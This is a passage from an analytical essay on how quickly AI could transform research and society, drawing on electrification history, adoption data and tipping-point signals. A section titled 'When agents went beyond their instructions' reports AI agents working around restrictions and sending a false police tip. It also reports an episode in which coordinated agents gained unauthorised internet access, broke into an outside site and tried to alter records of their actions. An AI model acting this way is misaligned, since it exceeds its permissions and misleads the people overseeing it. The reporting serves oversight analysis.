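Here *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more effort, so *E* grows in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which increases over time if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. As with *m* in the cascade model, a small change in *r* around 1 makes a large difference.

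Earlier estimates average *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The result is very different if *r* is slightly below 1. If *β* stays at 1.01 but *r* falls to 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Nine doublings take just over six years, and by the end AI is improving at less than a third of its original pace. The best estimates of *r*, for three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. But two of the three have 90% intervals that include 0.8, so the data do not rule out the slow case.

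We can't tell from METR's finding which case we are in. AI research can speed up because companies are automating more tasks, then level off once the easily automated ones run out. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the point where the loop would accelerate by itself, but that the newest systems are probably approaching it.

### Computing power, experiments and judgement

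Researchers usually have to test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips. Limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce runaway acceleration if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in a large one, but nobody knows how far this extends. The estimates of *r* come from years when computing power grew quickly, so they may overstate how much better software contributed by including gains that depended on more chips. New data centres take years to build, and opposition like that from American voters in November could delay them further.

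Anthropic and Redwood Research disagreed about how much these limits matter. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall AI progress would need about ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its staff. Redwood guessed that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better, although Claude had also improved by then.

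Some experiments also take a long time however many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but we do not know by how much. Data may become another limit, because the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Models can still learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology depends more on laboratory work, which takes longer and gives less certain results.

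According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the evidence that matters most for the feedback argument.

The last bottleneck lies outside AI research. An AI system might design a new medicine in a day, but a factory still has to produce it and patients still have to take it. Chan and colleagues point out that this bottleneck can make faster AI more dangerous, because harm sometimes needs less physical work than protection. A virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

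### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Judgement is hard to test with standard benchmarks, which mostly use questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI therefore tested whether AI models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in the first round, researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They judged the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. The leading models averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

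In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the staff standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index of standard tests.

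This is good evidence against a full handover. It is also consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because Epoch AI required finished work at a colleague's standard, whereas Anthropic counted work that people still supervised and could correct. The models' preference for their own output is a reason to be cautious about any figure that depends on a model's grading, including Anthropic's. But Claude rated who did the work, not how good it was, so the bias may not affect Anthropic's figure.

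A strict pass count can hide rapid progress. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although no model passed a task. If the next models improve as much again, they could pass several tasks at once. Eleven tasks at one research group are also a narrow sample of office work. However, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days, so the weakness is not limited to Epoch AI's tasks.

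Progress has also been uneven between fields. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies have aimed their training at problems whose answers are easy to verify. If the rate of progress doubles in these areas, AI may not be improving twice as fast at diagnosing patients or negotiating a budget.

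### When agents went beyond their instructions

An agent that works for hours without supervision can also do things nobody asked for. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

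In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic responded to its findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents models from reaching outside websites during tests, but it does not change how they react to a restriction. It also makes the tests less like how customers use the agents.

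The delay in discovering the false tip to the police is more worrying than the tip itself. Grid operators can detect lost demand from the grid's frequency, but no instrument detects a false message, so AI companies have to search for misbehaviour in a vast amount of ordinary work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system, which reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people examine about 50 of them. Human oversight therefore depends on whether the automatic systems rank the right cases highly.

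An incident at OpenAI, also disclosed in July 2026, is more relevant to how large numbers of AI systems might behave together. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on security tests and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but the agents coordinated through an improvised message board. They gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

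This is the closest real event to the cooperation between machines that Critch and Christiano imagined. It is still far from the production web, because all the agents belonged to one company, had similar assignments, and held no factories, money or legal authority. Even so, an organisation that relies on its agents working separately should test whether they do.

### What this means for hospitals, utilities and governments

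Software work was unusually easy to hand over to AI because it is digital, a computer can test much of the result, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Engineers can also often undo a failed change to a program in minutes, whereas a hospital cannot undo the effects of a wrong dose. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that most jobs involve other people and the physical world as well as computer use. The speed of change in programming is therefore a poor guide to how quickly nurses or grid engineers will hand over their work. Earlier technologies took decades to change how whole industries were organised.

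The change in software can reach a hospital or utility that has not adopted AI agents itself. Its suppliers may use agents to replace programs that they would once have altered a little each year. New software would then arrive sooner, while the hospital would have the same few people to test it. Code review is already a bottleneck in AI companies, and faster suppliers would shift some of that work to customers who know much less about the code. If many suppliers rely on the same model, all of a city's hospitals could discover the same mistake on the same day. If hospitals installed new versions at different times, the first could warn the rest.

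Faster AI progress also means that rules fall further behind, even if they take no longer to write. A rule on AI might take three years, about as long as the ride-through rule for data centres. If AI improves at twice its former pace during that time, it will make six years of progress at the old rate before the rule is finished. At ten times the pace, it would make thirty years of progress. A legislature that waits for a problem to become clear before drafting a rule would be regulating systems that companies had already replaced.

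Chan and colleagues conclude that governments need to prepare their responses in advance and require AI companies to report how far they have automated research. These reports would have to separate the code AI writes from the decisions it makes. At one company, in figures dated within about a month of each other, AI accounted for over 90% of code contributions, while 26% of research was AI-led and none was fully autonomous. A minister might act too early after seeing only the code figure, or wait too long after seeing only the figure for fully autonomous research.

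## Factory electrification and the argument that broad change takes decades

AI companies handed most of their programming to agents in less than two years. The best-known reason to doubt that the rest of society will move as fast comes from the history of electricity. American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when economists could not explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The case shows how slowly organisations can rearrange their work around a new technology, but because electric motors make no decisions, it cannot show what automated systems would do with authority.

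### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a factory worked before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were working. If a shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

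The first owners to buy electric motors replaced only the engine. They connected a motor to the existing shafts and belts, and in some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some manufacturers switched to what engineers called group drive, dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could stop without the others. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could use the space the shafts had taken up, and a broken motor stopped only one machine.

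Electric group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered total cost by less than 1%. An owner who looked only at the coal bill would have seen little reason to rebuild. Rearranging the work brought much larger gains. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so an average factory may have gained less.

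The table's early figures come from David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the later ones come from Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

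Most factories already had steam equipment that worked, and replacing it was not profitable. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, consider this the main reason for electrification's slow start. Some older plants still used motors to turn their ceiling shafts in the 1960s.

Other industries also had to change. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. Cheap electricity from power companies arrived later still. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Manufacturers also needed advice on reorganising their factories around the new motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending them motors and doing the engineering work for free.

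For about three decades, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, but then between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have reached almost all of manufacturing.

Electricity was only part of that cause. More than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this supply of labour, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. Investment was also high, so companies were building new plants in which they could use unit drive from the start. With different immigration laws or a different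 war, the surge might have come at another time, so the forty-year delay is not a rule about how long a new technology must take.

Most of American manufacturing changed within the fourth decade of electrification, though someone extrapolating from the first three would have expected very little change. A parliament that takes ten years to respond could have missed the surge even after thirty years of notice.

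### How long other technologies took

Writers choose electrification because its delay was striking, so data on many technologies are a better guide. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though they adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies has shrunk greatly, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. A technology's arrival in a country is therefore weak evidence of how much work people do with it. The 45-year average also includes many countries far from the inventors, so it probably overstates the wait in places like California.

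Technical progress can be much more abrupt than adoption. In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published a search for sudden jumps in almost forty measures of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new invention raised it by a hundred, that counted as a hundred-year jump. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a hundred years, including the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The group had looked for measures in which a jump seemed likely, so its results do not show how often an ordinary technology jumps.

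These jumps affected society very differently. The first Atlantic cable failed within weeks in 1858, and a lasting one followed only in 1866. Nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers within a few years, although very few countries had them. So a technology can change society quickly without spreading widely if it gives a few owners enough power. This is closer to what Davidson fears from AI than to what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

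### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people and organisations decide to use the products; and businesses, professions and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last two depend on how fast people can change. A company can release a free product to a billion devices in a day, but office workers still have to learn which tasks they can trust it with. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic and social effects to take decades.

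Products also improve through use, but this is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve by a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because developers could not put unreliable cars on public roads to learn faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay in other safety-critical fields. Even in safer fields, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules may prevent AI companies from learning from its data. Tests of new medicines or economic policies need people to take part, which limits how many tests can be run.

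The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean predictable either.

AI researchers have also predicted a long delay between machines being able to do all work and machines actually doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of work was 2116, almost seventy years later. But the median date for full automation had been 2164 in the previous year's survey. An estimate that moves by 48 years in one year is weak support for any particular delay, and both forecasts were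 made before most of the progress described in the last section.

*Lab vs. Life*, a review of the debate, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast includes choices they think people should make, such as policies about how to use AI. If governments or companies chose differently, AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, even if they are right about the obstacles.

### What changed by November 2026

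Some of the essay's judgements about AI's abilities are now outdated. In April 2025, it described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Eighteen months later, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code.

The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas they had led by 20 points in spring 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result strictly refutes the predictions, because AI only tied with the forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor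 had already objected that people often give to charity willingly. But the forecasting gap had almost closed by spring 2026, so it would be unwise to rely on a natural limit near the human level.

The claim about adoption does not depend on these predictions, and it is the part that Kapoor and Narayanan have kept. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still hold that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of social change more than the technology does.

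Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure most diseases soon. Others reply that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but treat it as the start of the inquiry, asking whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their position is less of a forecast of slowness than it first appears, because shorter trials would raise the limit on how fast medicine can change.

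They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI similarly found that no model could do the work of Epoch's own researchers to a colleague's standard. Both tests measured current agents, so they don't show how long these shortcomings will last.

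The 2025 essay maintained that its argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because benefits and harms come mostly from use. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) qualified this claim, calling the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. It added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception matters because METR already estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that acceleration leads to further acceleration, the framework would no longer imply that broad change takes decades.

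### Wide use and deep use

User counts make AI look like one of the fastest-spreading technologies in history, but they can be a misleading way to compare adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a chatbot can be free, while a computer cost a month's wages or more, and someone who has used a chatbot only once, to ask for a recipe, counts as a user.

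Hours of use give a different picture. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan sets the 40% beside an estimate that people used generative AI in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI raises output by about a quarter during the hours when people use it:

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

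At that rate, raising productivity across the economy by 10% would require AI in 40% of all working hours. But the estimates date from August 2024, before agents could work for hours without a person. Hours of use are a poor measure of the work an agent does overnight, so surveys would now also have to cover how much finished work comes from AI.

Businesses reported less use than individuals. In a regular survey by the US Census Bureau, 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, rising to about 9% in mid-2025. The survey counts a firm the same whether it uses AI for one task or for nearly everything, so it too measures how widely AI is used rather than how heavily. Both figures also predate most of the handover in programming, so they provide a baseline for judging 2026 but don't describe it. The Bank of England found more recently that few financial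 firms let advanced AI make core decisions. That is better evidence of shallow use, though it covers one country and one cautious industry.

Call centres are a harder test for the view that broad change takes decades. The work is digital, call records can be used to train a model, and mistakes are rarely fatal. If AI can replace workers quickly outside software, it should do so there. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though the timing does not prove that chatbots caused it.

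A fall of 5.3% in less than three years is about 2% a year, and at that rate employment would take about 35 years to halve. But the rate may not stay constant. Electric motors went from 5% to 25% of factory power in one decade and to 53% in the next. Even a slow decline is hard on some workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

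The Philippine industry association says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. This is compatible with a global decline, because the Philippine figure covers one country and includes other office work, and companies may be moving jobs there from richer countries while they automate. Employment may also lag behind AI use if AI answers more calls each year and managers only leave vacancies unfilled. The share of calls that people still handle would be a more direct measure, but neither figure provides it.

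### Software needs no new buildings

The most obvious objection to the comparison with electricity is that manufacturers had to wait for new buildings, machine tools and power stations, whereas most offices already own the computers they need to use AI. Software also costs little to copy.

Earlier software still spread slowly. David found that computers' share of the services provided by business equipment grew by about 26% a year between 1979 and 1997, doubling roughly every three years, though he had to extrapolate the last few years. Electric motors had spread on the factory floor at almost exactly the same rate between 1899 and 1914. When personal computers arrived, many companies used them to imitate the simple terminals of their old mainframes and left the work itself unchanged. David thinks companies began with whatever was easiest for the organisation. Rent software also needed no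 new buildings, yet it took more than a decade to reach a quarter of the apartment buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data.

An AI agent might redesign an office around itself, which a personal computer could not do. A bank's old programs resemble a factory's old shafts in that they still work and cost too much to replace. Sumner's rewrite of Bun in 11 days suggests that agents could remove much of that cost. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that developers can pay people to record themselves doing any job and then train a model on the recordings. The blogger has seen no good reason why AI could not learn everything people do, including managing other AI systems. In that case, AI could also do the kind of reorganising that factory owners in 1900 had to wait for.

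Recordings would capture some of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor consider an obstacle, but they would not give a system legal permission to act or make a patient's body respond sooner to a drug. As an invented example, suppose a hospital needs five years to introduce a new system, with two for the software, one for training staff, and two for testing and approval. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast, the total falls from 5 years to 3.2. If the hospital and its regulator also halve the time for the other two stages, it falls to 1.7. Faster software work alone might therefore shorten a delay by about a third, while adding institutional reform could shorten it by much more.

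### Whether competition forces companies to adopt

In Critch's production web, companies that keep human managers fall behind and must automate. Electrification suggests competitive pressure can take a long time to change existing companies. Old and new factories competed for decades, and power companies found it easier to sell to manufacturers building new plants than to those who already generated their own power.

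New companies may therefore matter more than converted ones. An accounting firm that starts with AI agents has no old routines to replace, and it can take on customers much faster than a manufacturer can build a second plant. If it takes business from older firms, AI does more of the country's accounting even if no existing office changes how it works. A survey that counts firms would barely show this, because it would count one large AI-based company the same as one small office that doesn't use AI.

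This route is much harder to take where newcomers need a licence, expensive equipment or years of trust. Cheap software alone doesn't let anyone open a hospital or run a regional power grid. Most of the evidence for slow change comes from these fields and from factories whose equipment lasts for decades. The evidence for fast change comes mainly from software companies and from individuals, such as the Robinhood customers with AI trading agents, who can adopt something new without asking anyone. Much of the economy lies between these groups, including accounting, law, advertising and most office administration. In that middle group, the surveys show many people trying AI but give little information about how much responsibility it has.

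Adopting AI slowly also gives a field only limited protection from fast change in another. Grid companies in Virginia faced a new hazard from the data centres built around them, whether or not they used AI in their own control rooms.

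## How abrupt change could be anticipated

Forecasts about AI often seem to contradict one another because they are about different things. In a review that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and social transformation. A capability exists once a system can do a task, usually inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when organisations build the capability into widely used products or routine work. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, employment or national security become measurable. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

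| Stage | What to measure | Decisions it can guide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How long a task an AI agent can finish alone; scores on tests that developers have not seen | Security measures, since a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it |
| Deployment | Share of decisions that nobody reviews; number of organisations that rely on one supplier | Limits on authority, backup staff, rules for shared suppliers |
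| Social transformation | Employment, wages, productivity | Retraining, education, taxes |

Most forecasting methods predict what AI systems will be able to do, but much of the trouble in the cases so far came from how systems were deployed. Without any new breakthrough in AI, rents rose where more landlords used the same software, and the data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time because companies had copied one another's designs.

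Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers, observations that should make planners revise their assumptions. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for AI-led research, which may not measure quite the same thing, rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. At that pace, a yearly review could detect the second trigger many months late.

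### Slow recovery near a tipping point

Early-warning signals might show that a system is becoming fragile even if nobody knows exactly how it works. They are based on the idea of a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further push moves a system into a different, lasting state. A clear lake that receives more and more fertiliser can suddenly turn green with algae, and may stay green after the fertiliser falls back to its earlier level. As the lake nears the threshold, the forces that restore its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from each storm or warm week, which scientists call critical slowing down.

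Let *x*(*t*) be the lake's distance from its usual state on day *t*. Suppose that a fraction *α* of this distance remains the next day, and that the weather adds a new random shock with variance *σ*²:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *αx*(*t*) + shock

Multiplying a quantity by *α* multiplies its variance by *α*². Once the fluctuations have settled down to a constant variance *V*, it must therefore satisfy *V* = *α*²*V* + *σ*², which gives

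*V* = *σ*²/(1 − *α*²)

The correlation between one day's value and the next, called the autocorrelation, equals *α*.

| *α* | Days until half of a shock has faded | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33*σ*² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26*σ*² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.25*σ*² |

The shocks are equally large in every row, and their effects pile up only because the lake recovers more slowly. At the tipping point, *α* reaches 1 and the lake no longer recovers at all. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simple model with two stable states.

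Variance alone can mislead. If *α* stays at 0.5 but stormier weather makes *σ*² four times as large, the variance rises to 5.33 times the old *σ*², almost the same as if only *α* had changed, rising to 0.9. But the lake would still recover as quickly as before. Checking the autocorrelation helps distinguish the two cases, because it would stay at 0.5 in the first. However, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) warn in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that changing the measuring instrument can distort both variance and autocorrelation, and that in some systems both fall before a shift.

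### Results from lakes and beehives

*Time scale of resilience loss* describes a successful experiment in which researchers fertilised a lake to provoke an algal bloom and took frequent measurements there and in a second lake that they left alone. They stopped adding fertiliser when autocorrelation rose in the fertilised lake. They had unusual advantages, since they knew what was pushing the lake and which change to expect, and they could see ordinary variation in the second lake.

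The signals do much worse at predicting shifts that nobody caused deliberately. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plant and animal plankton in nine lakes with long records in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type had a shift that looked like a true tipping point. Even when the researchers chose the ways of cleaning the data that produced the best predictions, most indicators did no better than guessing.

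*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested early-warning signals in ten Italian beehives. Five had heavy mite infestations and later collapsed, while the other five survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it ranked the hives that collapsed above those that survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With temperature readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66.

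Ten hives are too few to make these scores reliable, but the same study's simulations suggest a problem that more hives would not solve. With one year of data, no sampling rate gave a lasting signal, not even ten readings a day. The signals took about 1,600 days to become significant, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a system may slow down before it collapses without the slowdown showing up in the data in time, and that a signal may appear just as often in systems that survive.

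### The Atlantic circulation and stock markets

The best-known warning of this kind concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the currents that carry warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Fang and colleagues describe a study that found rising variance and autocorrelation in North Atlantic temperature and salinity from 1900 to 2020. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) estimates when the currents will collapse, although it calls the conditions for early warning only "marginally fulfilled".

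These studies infer the strength of the currents from the sea surface. A line of instruments across the Atlantic has measured the currents directly only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* cites an estimate that scientists need 29 to 67 years of such data to detect even a decline, which means some time between 2033 and 2071.

Climate models have not settled whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) will collapse abruptly. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes*, none of the models in the last major international assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but that assessment gave the result lower confidence than earlier assessments had. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated collapses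 and found that the standard indicators could not predict them 200 years ahead. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that the prediction methods assume a particular kind of tipping point, and that even the simulated collapses may be of another kind. The signals are a good reason to cut emissions, but a farmer in Ireland can't use them to decide when to change crops.

Finance has better data. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined five American and European stock indices before major crashes. Variance rose but autocorrelation did not, which suggests that shocks were growing rather than that markets were recovering more slowly. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index, they found 16 periods with a strong rise in variance. Nine preceded crises by between three months and five years,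 and seven were false alarms.

False alarms become a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose a hospital's computers fail badly in one month out of a hundred, and a signal precedes 90% of these failures but also appears in 10% of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months, the signal would give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve would be right. The signal is still useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. A beekeeper could treat a hive after a doubtful warning, as Proverbio and colleagues suggest, but a government could hardly close its stock exchange at every warning if eleven in twelve were false.

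### Shifts that come without slowing down

Critical slowing down happens when a gradual change wears away a system's ability to recover. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe three other ways in which a system can shift suddenly, none of which produces it:

- A random fluctuation happens to be large enough to carry a stable system over the threshold.
- Conditions change faster than the system can adjust, although it would have survived the same change at a slower pace.
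- An outside shock pushes the system straight into another state.

The trigger in Virginia was an outside shock. Statistics about electricity demand would not have revealed that somebody had tightened the bolts on a power line incorrectly. The Flash Crash began and ended between two daily closing prices, so nobody could have seen it coming in daily data. Second-by-second prices might have shown that traders were nervous, but not that a fund company was about to start a program that ran regardless of price.

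Changes that are too fast for the system matter most for AI. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* gives an example from a detailed climate model. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the Atlantic circulation stayed stable through 5.5 °C of warming. When it rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at 2 °C. A safe temperature limit estimated from the slow simulation would therefore have been too high for the fast ones. Similarly, a tax office might cope well if AI took over its work over twenty years but badly if the handover took two, and experience with the slow handover would not reveal the danger of the fast one.

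*Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which shifts in connected systems occurred without early-warning signals. The claim about delegated systems concerns connected systems, so monitoring for these signals may fail where people would need it most.

### Whether any social data could support the method

Rocha and colleagues suggest trying the signals on food prices, voting, inequality and the decline of democracies. The first obstacle is getting enough data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a single estimate of variance or autocorrelation needs at least 30 to 50 observations, and a trend needs several such estimates.

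| How often the figure appears | Time needed for one estimate |
|---|---|
| Every four years (national elections) | 120–200 years |
| Yearly (inequality) | 30–50 years |
| Monthly (food prices) | 2.5–4 years |
| Daily (hospital waiting times) | 1–2 months |

Measuring more often helps only if the system changes quickly. If trust in courts takes years to recover from a scandal, a daily survey would mostly record the same opinion. Food prices change fast enough for frequent measurement to help, but wars and droughts also make them more variable, which could be mistaken for growing fragility.

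Records of individual people can be much denser. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) searched students' mathematics practice scores for signs that they would stop practising. Many signals came long before a student dropped out and looked like false alarms, but about 78% of the students with early signals had gone through some other major change in their scores. The signals may therefore have reflected real instability. However, counting any large change as a success after the event makes a method much harder to prove wrong, and a school still could not tell from a signal whether a student was about to improve or give up.

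Nobody can yet calculate a false-alarm rate for whole societies. Researchers mostly document shifts that happened, as Rocha and colleagues note, and rarely the societies that came through similar pressures unchanged. Existing maps of ecosystem resilience sometimes contradict one another, and their makers have not assessed the errors.

Measuring directly how quickly a system recovers may be more useful than inferring it from statistics. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend doing this where possible, by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return. Nobody can do this to a country, but an organisation can switch off a delegated system for an hour and time how long its staff take to catch up. A single drill like this measures recovery without years of data.

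### What forecasting records show

People can also estimate how likely an event is, and AI has become about as good at this as the best human forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Ben Wilson reported a statistical tie between AI and professional forecasters in a separate Metaculus comparison, which used questions from May to August.

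AI forecasts of this quality could help with deployment. A health ministry could ask every morning how likely each of its suppliers is to fail within a month, which no team of experts would have time to estimate. But a tie shows only that people and AI did equally well on questions about the next few months. Sarma and colleagues doubt that such skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. In one tournament, expert forecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months of discussion. Asking more AI systems may add little, because they tend to make the same errors.

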